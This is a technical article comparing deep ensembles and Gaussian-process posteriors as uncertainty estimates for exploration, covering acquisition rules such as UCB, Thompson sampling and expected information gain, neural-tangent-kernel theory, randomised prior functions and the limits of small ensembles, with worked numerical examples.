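# Deep Ensembles and Gaussian-Process Posteriors as Uncertainty Estimates for Exploration

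## What exploration asks of an uncertainty estimate

Gaussian processes and deep ensembles are statistical models that give an uncertainty along with each prediction. Researchers use them in Bayesian optimisation, active learning and reinforcement learning, where a system collects its own data and each observation may require a chemical synthesis, a long simulation or a robot trial. The system therefore has few observations and must choose where to make the next one. The predicted value alone is a poor guide, because a promising prediction may be based on ten nearby observations or none.

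*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of finding the hottest spot in a building with a network of sensors whose batteries drain with each reading. A search that always reads the sensor with the highest predicted temperature tends to get stuck at the first warm spot, while one that always reads the sensor with the most uncertain temperature ends up mapping the whole building, including the cold areas. A sensible rule has to balance reading where the predicted temperature is high against reading where it is uncertain.

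The general procedure, as in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025), is a loop. A surrogate model, which stands in for the expensive function, starts from a prior distribution over functions, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior. An acquisition function uses the posterior to score every candidate input. The system observes the outcome at the top-scoring candidate (or at several at once), adds it to the data and starts again. The surrogate's uncertainty affects the search only through those scores, so an error in the uncertainty does harm only when it changes which candidate scores highest.

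### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

Uncertainty is epistemic when it comes from a lack of data, which more observations can remedy, and aleatoric when it comes from noise in the outcomes, which they cannot reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as whether the coin will land heads or tails. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because a dictionary can settle it, while uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric because nothing can settle it in advance.

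The line between noise and ignorance depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of objects that overlap when the learner measures one feature and separate cleanly when it measures two, so the same uncertainty can be noise under one description and ignorance under another. They count as epistemic both uncertainty about which function in a chosen class fits best and uncertainty about whether that class was the right one to choose. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually refers only to uncertainty about a model's parameters after training, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). A model from the wrong class of functions can have very little parameter uncertainty left and still be far from the truth.

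Exploration should target only epistemic uncertainty. Prediction error mixes it with aleatoric uncertainty, and Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) describe the resulting failure in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction error keeps returning to situations with random outcomes, however familiar they are, because the error there never shrinks. This is called the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows unpredictable images forever.

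### Four families of model

A Gaussian process (GP) is a prior over functions: for any finite set of inputs, the function's values there follow one joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ fixes that distribution by giving the covariance between the values at two inputs. Rasmussen and Williams explain the method in *Regression*, the second chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006). Suppose that each observation equals the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. After $n$ observations the posterior is again a Gaussian process, and its mean and variance at an input $x$ are

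$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x .$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of observed inputs, $k_x$ holds those between $x$ and each observed input, and $y$ holds the observed outcomes. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the observations. Its formula does not include $y$, so with a fixed kernel the variance depends on the observations only through their inputs.

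For example, suppose the only observation is at $x = 0$, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. Suppose also that the kernel is the squared-exponential $k(x,x') = \exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$ with $\ell = 1$, where the length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably. The posterior variance at $x$ is then $1 - e^{-x^2}/1.01$. It is about 0.0099 at the observed point, just under the noise variance. It rises to about 0.229 at $x = 0.5$ and about 0.982 at $x = 2$, which is almost the whole prior variance.

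The standard algorithm for computing an exact GP posterior factorises the matrix $K + \sigma_n^2 I$, which has a row for each of the $n$ observations. The factorisation takes about $n^3/6$ operations, and the variance of each prediction takes about $n^2/2$ more. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the training computation by eight. For a robot-arm data set with 44,484 training cases, the factorisation takes roughly 15 trillion operations, and fitting the kernel's parameters repeats it at every step. Rasmussen and Williams instead used an approximation based on a subset of 4,096 cases. Reinforcement learning requires still more computation, since a model of the environment needs one GP for each dimension of the state and another for the reward.

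A variational GP reduces this computation by summarizing the posterior with a small set of $m$ inducing points. Fitting adjusts a Gaussian distribution over the function's values at those points to bring the resulting posterior as close as possible to the exact one. According to Caron and colleagues, the matrix inversion then takes on the order of $m^3$ operations instead of $n^3$, and a prediction takes $m^2$ instead of $n^2$. They used 20 inducing points for 100 observations in a one-dimensional demonstration. The saving grows with the data, but so does the amount of detail the inducing points must represent.

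A deep kernel uses a neural network to map each input to a short list of features, which become the inputs to a GP. The network and the GP are trained together on one objective. This helps when the input has many dimensions, because the distance between raw inputs is then often a poor guide to how similar their outcomes will be. The GP's computation still grows with the cube of the number of observations, so in practice deep kernels usually use inducing points as well. In the same demonstration, the variational version trained more than 15 times faster than the exact one. However, the network may introduce a new error by giving two quite different inputs nearly the same features, in which case the GP treats an unexplored input as a familiar one.

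A deep ensemble drops the GP altogether. The recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network, or member, outputs a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a noise variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, and training maximises the probability that these assign to the observed outcomes. The members start from different random weights and see the data in different random orders. All of them train on the full data set: Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried giving each member its own random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and performance got worse. They recommend five members by default, plus an optional step that trains on slightly perturbed inputs. The ensemble's mean $\mu_*$ is the average of the members' means, and its variance is

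$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2(x) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\mu_m(x)-\mu_*(x)\big)^2 .$$

In a deep ensemble, the average of the members' noise variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of their means measures epistemic uncertainty, as $\sigma^2(x)$ does in a GP. Training takes as much computation as training $M$ ordinary networks, which can run in parallel, and the time for one pass through the data grows only linearly with $n$.

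The deep-ensemble recipe has no explicit prior or posterior, and its inventors offered it as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Hoffmann and Elster (2021) showed in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* that it can still be interpreted in Bayesian terms. With a standard penalty on large weights, each trained member sits at a local peak of the posterior over network weights, and the ensemble replaces that posterior with $M$ equally weighted points. This approximation ignores the width of each peak, so the spread of the members' predictions can be well below the true epistemic uncertainty. Theory also links the spread of very wide networks to the variance of a particular GP. The GP remains the natural first choice for small problems. *Deep ensembles*, a tutorial for Secondmind Labs' optimisation library Trieste, recommends ensembles for larger data sets and warns that finding a network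 architecture that works on a small one took a long time.

### Three ways to turn uncertainty into a choice

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule scores an input as $\mu(x) + \beta^{1/2}\sigma(x)$, the predicted mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. An input can score highly because its predicted value is high or because its value is very uncertain. Suppose the observation at 0 in the example above is 1, and the only candidates are 0.5 and 2. Their posterior means are 0.87 and 0.13, and their standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.99. With a multiplier of 1, the scores are 1.35 and 1.12, so the rule selects 0.5, which is close to the known good point. With a multiplier of 2, the scores are 1.83 and 2.12, so it explores by selecting 2. The choice switches at a multiplier of about 1.44.

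Thompson sampling draws one function from the posterior and picks the input where that function is highest. This is equivalent to drawing the next input from the posterior distribution of the maximiser's location, the form used in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020). With the same two candidates, Thompson sampling picks $x = 2$ about 20% of the time. It has no multiplier to set, because the width of the posterior determines how often it explores.

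Expected information gain (EIG) leaves the predicted value out. It is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the unknown function $f$ from one more observation, with entropy $H$ as the measure of uncertainty. Writing $D$ for the data so far and $y$ for the unseen outcome at $x$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[f \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[f \mid D, x, y].$$

This form is awkward. It calls for a new posterior for every candidate and every possible outcome, and the entropy of a function with infinitely many values is not even well defined. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both troubles by a rearrangement. Start from Bayes' rule, written as a ratio:

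$$\frac{p(f \mid D, x, y)}{p(f \mid D)} = \frac{p(y \mid x, f)}{p(y \mid x, D)} .$$

Take logarithms of both sides and average over functions drawn from the posterior and outcomes drawn from those functions. The left side becomes the expected fall in the entropy of $f$, which is the EIG. The right side becomes a difference between two entropies of the outcome:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{f}\, H[y \mid x, f].$$

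The EIG is the total entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the function were known, which is due to noise. Houlsby and colleagues call their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the score is high where the posterior's overall prediction is uncertain but each function in the posterior gives a confident prediction. Older methods that used only the total entropy worked for regression with constant noise, but where the noise varies, they could repeatedly query the noisiest region.

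For a GP both entropies are entropies of Gaussians. The outcome has variance $\sigma^2(x) + \sigma_n^2$ before the function is known and $\sigma_n^2$ afterwards, and the entropy of a Gaussian is half the logarithm of its variance plus a constant. The constants cancel:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

In the one-observation example, this comes to about 1.59 nats at $x = 0.5$ and 2.30 nats at $x = 2$ (a nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Measuring again at $x = 0$ would still give 0.34 nats, because the first reading was noisy.

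For an ensemble, the $M$ members take the place of the posterior over functions. The total entropy becomes that of the members' predictive distributions mixed in equal parts, and the average entropy becomes the mean of the members' own entropies. The difference between the two is the Jensen-Shannon divergence among the members, a standard measure of how far several distributions lie apart:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx H\!\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big[p_m(y \mid x)\big].$$

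The mixture's entropy has no closed form, so a program has to estimate it, for instance by sampling. Unlike the GP formula, the divergence also has an upper limit of $\log M$ nats, because it measures the information that one outcome gives about which of the $M$ members produced it. With five members the limit is 1.61 nats, while the GP in the example reaches 2.30 at $x = 2$. Where the members' predictions hardly overlap, every input scores near the limit, and ranking those inputs by score means little. Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same variance removes the limit. If all members have the same noise variance, the score then takes the GP form, with the variance of the members' means in place of $\sigma^2(x)$. This score overstates the divergence because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance.

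Expected information gain (EIG) alone suits a system whose goal is to learn the whole function. Srinivas and colleagues note that picking the most informative input at each step gains at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same size could give. For a system that must also earn reward, Caron and colleagues multiply the EIG by a weight and add it to the reward as a bonus.

### Ranking, scale, coverage and correlation

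The quality of an uncertainty estimate depends on at least four separate properties, though people often treat quality as a single property. Acquisition rules differ in which of the four they need.

An estimate ranks inputs correctly if it gives larger values to inputs with more epistemic uncertainty. A correct ranking is enough for EIG with constant noise and one observation at a time. EIG then increases with epistemic variance, so the input with the highest EIG is the one with the largest standard deviation, as Srinivas and colleagues note. Halving every standard deviation would not change the choice. If the noise varies across inputs, the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance must be ranked correctly, so an error in the noise estimate can also lead to the wrong choice.

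Scale is whether the standard deviations are the right size. UCB depends on scale because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. If the surrogate in the example halved its standard deviations, a multiplier of 2 would act as a multiplier of 1, and the rule would choose 0.5 when it should choose 2. Tuning the multiplier can correct such errors only if the standard deviations are wrong by the same factor everywhere. Thompson sampling also depends on scale but has no multiplier to adjust. An EIG bonus depends on scale when it is traded off against a reward.

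An exact posterior can still have the wrong scale if the kernel is wrong. In the example, changing the length-scale to 0.3 raises the variance at $x = 0.5$ from 0.229 to 0.94, and changing it to 3 lowers the variance to 0.04. The variance grows with distance from the observation under all three length-scales, so $x = 0.5$ always ranks below $x = 2$, but the variance at $x = 0.5$ is more than twenty times larger with the shortest length-scale than with the longest.

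Coverage is how often a model's intervals contain the true value, compared with their stated level. A 95% interval should miss one time in twenty. Calibration error is the gap between stated and observed frequencies, averaged over levels. Coverage depends on the predicted mean as much as the variance, because even a wide interval can miss the true value if it is centered in the wrong place. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, an average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which has to hold at nearly every input. A model that gave every input an interval of the same width could have perfect marginal coverage, but the widths would give no information about where to search. Search also favors inputs with high scores, so average coverage over typical inputs may not reflect coverage at the inputs it visits.

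UCB depends most directly on coverage, because its score is meant to be a plausible upper limit on the function's value. If the interval at the true maximum lies too low, the search may not sample that point for a very long time. EIG for a single observation does not use the true value, so it does not depend on coverage in this way.

The true function is usually hidden, so coverage tests check intervals for the noisy outcomes instead. Hoffmann and Elster observe that where noise dominates, ignoring the width of each posterior peak, as an ensemble does, hardly changes the total variance but can badly understate the epistemic part. An ensemble can therefore pass a calibration test on outcomes even though its epistemic variance, which steers exploration, is much too small.

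A marginal prediction gives an error bar for one input and leaves out the correlation between inputs. A joint predictive distribution covers several inputs together, including how their errors are correlated, and a GP provides it with the same formulas. This matters when the system picks several inputs at once. In the example, observations at 2 and 2.1 have an EIG of 2.30 nats each. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes adding such single-input scores as the customary practice, which gives 4.60 nats for the pair. The joint gain is only 2.83 nats, because the two readings would measure almost the same thing. For a pair at $-2$ and 2, the sum and the joint gain are both 4.60 nats. The summed scores of the two pairs are therefore almost equal, with the less informative pair slightly ahead.

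Thompson sampling needs correlations as well, even for one choice at a time, since it draws a whole function. If a program draws the values at 0.5 and 2 independently, the chance of picking 2 rises from 20% to 25%. The effect is small here but grows with the number of candidates. Over 2,000 closely spaced inputs with equal means and variances, the highest independent draw lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a smooth function sampled on the same grid seldom gets that high. Independent draws therefore favour uncertain regions far more than joint draws from the posterior would.

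How useful an ensemble is for exploration depends on how the software uses it. Each member is a complete function, so picking a member at random and maximising it is a crude form of Thompson sampling that preserves correlations between inputs, though it has only $M$ functions to draw from. Secondmind Labs explain that the Trieste library reduces the ensemble to one Gaussian per input. This is enough for rules that need only a mean and a variance, but not for those that need covariance between inputs, such as the library's entropy-based method for choosing batches.

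### The claim under test

Caron and colleagues compared a GP, a deep kernel and an ensemble as surrogates in a small reinforcement-learning task, and the ensemble performed only slightly worse. They concluded that an ensemble's predictive distribution may lack the coverage of a GP's, but that "it still provides a sufficiently reliable signal for exploration".

The formulas give this a good deal of support in one setting. With constant noise and single observations, EIG needs only a correct ranking, so an ensemble could have poor coverage and still explore exactly as a GP would. In the experiment, the agent's EIG bonus was added to a reward, so scale also mattered, although a well-chosen weight on the bonus can correct for a uniform error. Whether the ranking stays correct when coverage fails depends on the kind of failure. An ensemble keeps its ranking if its intervals are too narrow by the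 same factor everywhere, but if its members happen to agree in a region without data, both its coverage and its ranking will be wrong there, and exploration is supposed to find such regions.

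## Theory: when an ensemble's spread equals a Gaussian-process variance

If every layer of a network is infinitely wide, an exact formula gives how much the members of a deep ensemble disagree at each input. The formula closely resembles the GP posterior variance. Comparing the two shows when an ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty in the same order as a GP, and how much the scale of its uncertainty can differ from the GP's even then.

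### Why very wide networks behave like Gaussian processes

Take a network with one hidden layer of $H$ neurons,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} a_i\,\phi(w_i^\top x),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and all the weights $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Before training, the output at any input is a sum of $H$ independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows, and the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a GP. Its kernel, $k_0(x,x')$, is the average product of one neuron's outputs at the two inputs.

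The argument extends to deeper networks one layer at a time, as in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Given the average products of one layer's outputs, the inputs to the next layer are exactly Gaussian at any width, because the weights are Gaussian. In a finite network those average products are random, but their variance shrinks in proportion to one over the width, so they become fixed numbers in the infinite-width limit.

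Training changes the distribution. When a small step of gradient descent on the squared error moves the weights, the prediction at $x$ changes by a weighted sum of the current errors at the training inputs. The weight on the error at $x'$ is proportional to

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

the neural tangent kernel, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. It is large when the weight changes that alter the output at $x'$ also alter the output at $x$. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, review the proofs that in the infinite-width limit $\Theta$ depends only on the architecture and stays constant throughout training. Writing $X$ for the training inputs and $y$ for their outcomes, the fully trained network is then

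$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

Each member keeps its random starting function $f_0$ and adds a correction that makes it fit every outcome exactly. The members disagree only because their starting functions differ.

### Why ordinary training does not sample the posterior

This formula is almost a standard recipe for sampling the posterior of a GP with kernel $k$ and noiseless observations, which is to draw a function from the prior and then add $k(x,X)\,k(X,X)^{-1}$ times that function's errors at the observed inputs. The draw and the correction must use the same kernel, but a trained network draws its starting function from $k_0$ and corrects it with $\Theta$.

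The two kernels differ because $\Theta$ sums contributions from all the weights. The output weights contribute exactly $k_0$, and the hidden weights contribute the rest. Training can change the hidden weights, but the function at initialization has covariance $k_0$, which omits their contribution. The distribution of trained networks is a GP posterior only if one kernel is a multiple of the other, which is not the case for ordinary networks. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) confirms that, without modification, even an infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks cannot be interpreted as a Bayesian posterior.

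A small example shows how large the mismatch is. Let $\phi$ be the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Let all inputs have length 1, so the angle between two inputs measures how different they are. After one noiseless observation, the variances at three angles from the observed input are as follows.

| Angle from the observed input | Posterior variance, GP with $k_0$ | Spread of ordinary trained networks | Posterior variance, GP with $\Theta$ |
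|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.0145 | 0.0149 | 0.083 |
| 60° | 0.315 | 0.324 | 0.778 |
| 90° | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.975 |

The spread is within about 3% of the posterior variance for $k_0$, the prior from which the networks start. The spread can therefore be close to a posterior variance without being exactly one, at least with one observation. The means differ more. At 60° the networks predict 0.47 times the observed outcome on average, while the GP with $k_0$ predicts 0.61 times. The networks' mean equals that of the GP with $\Theta$, whose posterior variance is 5.6 times the spread at 10° but only 2.1 times at 90°. Relative to that GP, the ensemble ranks the three inputs correctly by variance, but no single multiplier corrects its scale.

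### A random function that training cannot change

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an exploring agent that has not yet received any reward. Every member of its ensemble can fit the data by predicting zero everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited, which leaves the agent no incentive to go there. Osband et al. concluded that an exploring agent needs a source of uncertainty that does not come from the observed data.

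Their remedy is to give each member a second network with random weights that stay fixed during training. The member's prediction is the sum of the trainable network and this "prior" network, and training fits the sum to the data. Where there are observations, the trainable network compensates for the prior network and the members agree. Elsewhere, the prior networks help keep the members' predictions different.

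For models that are linear in their weights, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose the prior on the weights is $N(0, \lambda I)$ and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. Each member draws its own prior weights $\tilde\theta$ and its own noisy copy of the outcomes, $\tilde y_i \sim N(y_i, \sigma^2)$, and minimises

$$\sum_i \big(\tilde y_i - x_i^\top \theta\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert \theta - \tilde\theta \rVert^2 .$$

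In a model with two weights, $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, with $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and a single observation at $x = (1,0)$, the variance of $\theta_1$ across members is 0.0099, which equals the posterior variance. The observation gives no information about $\theta_2$, so each member keeps its own draw $\tilde\theta_2$ and the variance stays at the prior value of 1. An ordinary penalty on large weights pulls them toward zero instead of toward $\tilde\theta$. Every member then sets $\theta_2 = 0$, so the ensemble's variance for $\theta_2$ is 0 instead of the posterior value of 1.

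Without a penalty, gradient descent would leave $\theta_2$ at its random starting value. The amount of disagreement between members would then depend on how the programmer initialised the weights, a choice usually made to help training. Osband and colleagues suggest that the separate prior network helps because the initial weights no longer have to both determine this disagreement and make training work well.

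The proof needs a model that is linear in its weights, and infinitely wide networks behave like one during training. He and colleagues observe, however, that randomised priors still leave the mismatch between $k_0$ and $\Theta$. They remove it by adding the missing variance directly. Each member receives an extra function

$$\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)^\top \theta^*,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the member's starting weights and $\theta^*$ is a fresh random draw of the weights with the final layer set to zero. In the wide limit $\delta$ is a GP with kernel $\Theta - k_0$, independent of $f_0$, so the sum $f_0 + \delta$ is a GP with kernel $\Theta$. Training never changes $\delta$. The draw and the correction now use the same kernel, and each trained member is an exact sample from the posterior of the GP with $\Theta$. The extra computation is negligible. To allow for noisy observations,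 each member again trains on noisy copies of the outcomes, with a penalty for moving away from its starting weights.

He et al. also prove that, without noise, the variance of an infinite ordinary ensemble lies between those of the two GPs, as in the table. The modified ensemble is therefore never more confident than the ordinary one, but this helps only if the ordinary one was overconfident.

Their experiments support this. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons on 20 points from $y = x\sin x$, grouped in two clusters. Only the modified ensemble matched the exact variance of the GP with $\Theta$, while the ordinary ensemble and the one with randomised priors were overconfident away from the data. They also trained on the first 700,000 flights of 2008 and predicted delays for later ones. The modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the flights immediately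 after the training period, but better on flights further from it. On a harder image task, with unfamiliar images mixed into the test set, the modified and ordinary ensembles showed no clear difference. They did not test exploration, and named active learning and reinforcement learning as future work.

### Spread as the effect of adding capacity

The networks in the previous sections disagree because they start from different random functions. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies the disagreement that remains without this source. Each ensemble member is a random-feature model, which resembles a network whose hidden layers stay random while only the output weights are trained. A member's prediction $h(x)$ is a weighted sum of $D$ random features of the input, divided by $\sqrt D$. Each member draws its own features,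 and training adjusts only the weights. With $N$ observations and $D > N$, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, so the only randomness is in the features.

The analysis splits each member's features at a new input $x$ into two parts. The first is a linear function of the features at the training inputs and gives the same prediction for every member, $k(x,X)K^{-1}y$, where $k$ is the average product of feature values and $K$ holds its values at pairs of training inputs. An infinitely wide model makes exactly this prediction. The second part is uncorrelated with the features at the training inputs and makes individual members deviate from this prediction. If the deviations average to zero, an infinite ensemble of finite-width models makes the same prediction as one infinitely wide model.

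For Gaussian features the average is exactly zero, because uncorrelated Gaussian variables are independent. Dern and colleagues state the same result for nearly any features without heavy tails, but a lack of correlation alone does not guarantee an exact zero. Suppose there is one observation, with outcome $y$, and each feature is equally likely to have the value 1 at the observed input and 2 at a new one, or 2 at the observed input and $-1$ at the new one. The kernel between the two inputs is then $(2 - 2)/2 = 0$, so the infinitely wide model predicts 0 at the new input. Members with two features predict $0.375y$ on average. As the number of features $D$ grows, this gap shrinks roughly as $0.48y/D$, to about $0.002y$ with 200 features, so the equivalence is still a very good approximation for wide members. In the simulations by Dern and colleagues, the average of 10,000 ReLU models with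 200 features each, trained on six points, was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide model.

Since the members scatter around the infinitely wide model, their variance is the expected squared difference between a finite model's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. It measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would change with more data, and in general the two need not agree.

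With Gaussian features they do agree, up to a factor. Given the features at the training inputs, the leftover part at $x$ is independent noise whose variance is proportional to $r^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)K^{-1}k(X,x)$, the noise-free GP posterior variance. Averaging over the training features then requires the mean of the inverse of a random matrix, which for Gaussian entries is the identity divided by $D - N - 1$. The result, valid for $D > N + 1$, is

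$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}, \qquad \lVert h_\infty\rVert^2 = y^\top K^{-1} y .$$

The squared norm of the fitted function, $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$, is large when the kernel makes the observed outcomes improbable. Neither this norm nor the denominator depends on $x$, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the GP does.

The scale of the ensemble's variance, however, depends on the number of features $D$, even when the data and the GP posterior stay the same. For $N = 6$ and $D = 200$, the squared norm is divided by 193. If the outcomes come from the GP prior, the squared norm is $N$ on average, so a typical factor is $6/193$, or about 0.031, and the ensemble's standard deviation is about 18% of the GP's. With $D = 400$, the factor is $6/393$, or about 0.015, and the standard deviation falls to 12% of the GP's. To match the GP's exploration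 bonus, a search using the upper confidence bound would need a multiplier 5.7 times the GP's with 200 features and 8.1 times the GP's with 400.

A single corrected multiplier also won't work for a whole search, because the factor changes as $N$ grows. With $D = 200$ and a squared norm equal to $N$, it rises from 0.031 after 6 observations to about 1 after 100 and about 3 after 150. The ensemble therefore begins very overconfident and ends underconfident relative to the GP. Doubling all the outcomes also doubles the ensemble's standard deviations but doesn't change those of a GP with a fixed kernel.

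These models also fit noisy outcomes exactly, so all members agree at every observed input and the ensemble's estimated value of a repeat measurement is zero. In the one-observation GP example, by contrast, measuring again at the same input gave 0.34 nats of information.

With other features, the ensemble's spread may not even rank inputs in the same order as the GP variance. A ReLU feature of a low-dimensional input depends on only a few random numbers, so its values at enough training inputs can determine its value everywhere. The leftover part is then uncorrelated with the training features but not independent of them, and the factor can vary with $x$. Dern and colleagues construct a minimal example with one feature and one observation, in which two new inputs have the same GP variance. At the first input, the leftover part is large when the training feature is small, and the factor is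 $12.5/9$, or 1.39. At the second, it is large when the training feature is large, and the factor is $12.5/16$, or 0.78. The spread at the first input is 1.8 times the spread at the second, so the ensemble would still prefer the first if its GP variance were slightly lower.

They then compared the two variances for ReLU features with $N = 6$ and $D = 200$, using 20,000 models to estimate the spread, and the curves differed substantially across the input range. They warn that ensemble variance may not give a useful balance of exploration and exploitation. However, they did not test this in a search, and a variance curve with the wrong shape can still peak at the right inputs.

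### What five members can represent

The formulas so far describe the distribution that ensemble members are drawn from. An ensemble of $M$ networks is a small sample from it, which limits the estimate in three ways even if the distribution matches the posterior exactly.

The variance estimate is noisy. For $M$ independent Gaussian predictions with true variance $\sigma^2$ and sample variance $s^2$, the quantity $(M-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $M-1$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $M-1$ and its variance is $2(M-1)$, so the relative standard deviation of $s^2$ is $\sqrt{2/(M-1)}$. For five members, this is 71%, and the estimate lies between 0.18 and 2.4 times the true variance with 90% probability. The usual ensemble formula divides by $M$ instead of $M-1$, which makes the five-member estimate 20% too low on average.

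This noise can make the ensemble rank inputs by variance in the wrong order. If one input has twice the variance of another and the two estimates are independent, a five-member ensemble misranks them 26% of the time. Errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be correlated because each member is a smooth function, so the problem is worst when comparing distant regions, which is often the comparison that matters in exploration.

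An ensemble's estimate of the covariance between inputs has low rank. The estimate uses the $M$ members' deviations from their average, which sum to zero, so at most $M-1$ of them are linearly independent. A five-member ensemble therefore has at most four independent directions of uncertainty, however many inputs there are. Conditioning a Gaussian with this covariance on noise-free values at four well-chosen inputs removes all its uncertainty. A batch method that relied on this covariance would assign almost no value to a fifth experiment, whereas a GP with a squared-exponential kernel would still be uncertain.

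The expected information gain (EIG) of an ensemble with $M$ members is at most $\log M$ nats, whether from a single observation or a whole batch. An ensemble would therefore need at least 10 members to match the 2.30 nats from the single observation at $x = 2$ in the GP example, and at least 100 to match the 4.60 nats from the pair at $-2$ and 2.

| Members | Relative standard deviation of the variance estimate | Maximum rank of the covariance | Maximum EIG (nats) |
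|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 4 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 47% | 9 | 2.30 |
| 50 | 20% | 49 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 14% | 99 | 4.61 |

### Whether the spread has to match a posterior

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that an ensemble can count as Bayesian without drawing its members from the posterior. They take the goal to be the predictive distribution, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Sampling from the posterior is one way to approximate this average, but not always an efficient one, because settings that produce nearly the same function are redundant. Many Bayesian approximations take all their samples from one region of good weights, where the functions are similar. Ensemble members trained from separate starting points tend to end in different regions, so a few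 of them can cover more of the functions that matter to the average.

They tested this on a one-dimensional problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, to get a near-exact predictive distribution as a reference. Fifty independently trained networks closely matched this reference, including in the gaps between clusters of data, where a standard variational approximation was far too confident. Adding networks kept improving the match, whereas drawing more samples from the variational approximation barely helped. This is good evidence that the spread of a large ensemble can be about right where there are no data. However, fifty networks is ten times the usual number, and the variational method is a weak baseline.

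Hoffmann and Elster suggest accounting for the uncertainty that separate members leave out by replacing each member's point estimate with a narrow Gaussian around its final-layer weights. They calculate the Gaussian's width in closed form from the trained network. This adds a positive term to the epistemic variance without retraining, and the term approaches zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

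Another defence of ensembles is to choose a prior that makes the ensemble the correct posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links ensembles to Bayesian neural networks through empirical Bayes, which means fitting the prior to the data. If the prior can be any distribution over weights, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its mass on the best-fitting weights. Updating this prior on the data doesn't change it, so the posterior is also a set of point masses, like an ensemble. This is weak support for using ensembles in exploration, because a prior fitted to the data is the opposite of what Osband and colleagues wanted. Also, when many settings of the weights fit equally well, any mixture of them is an equally good prior, so the argument does not determine how much the ensemble members should disagree.

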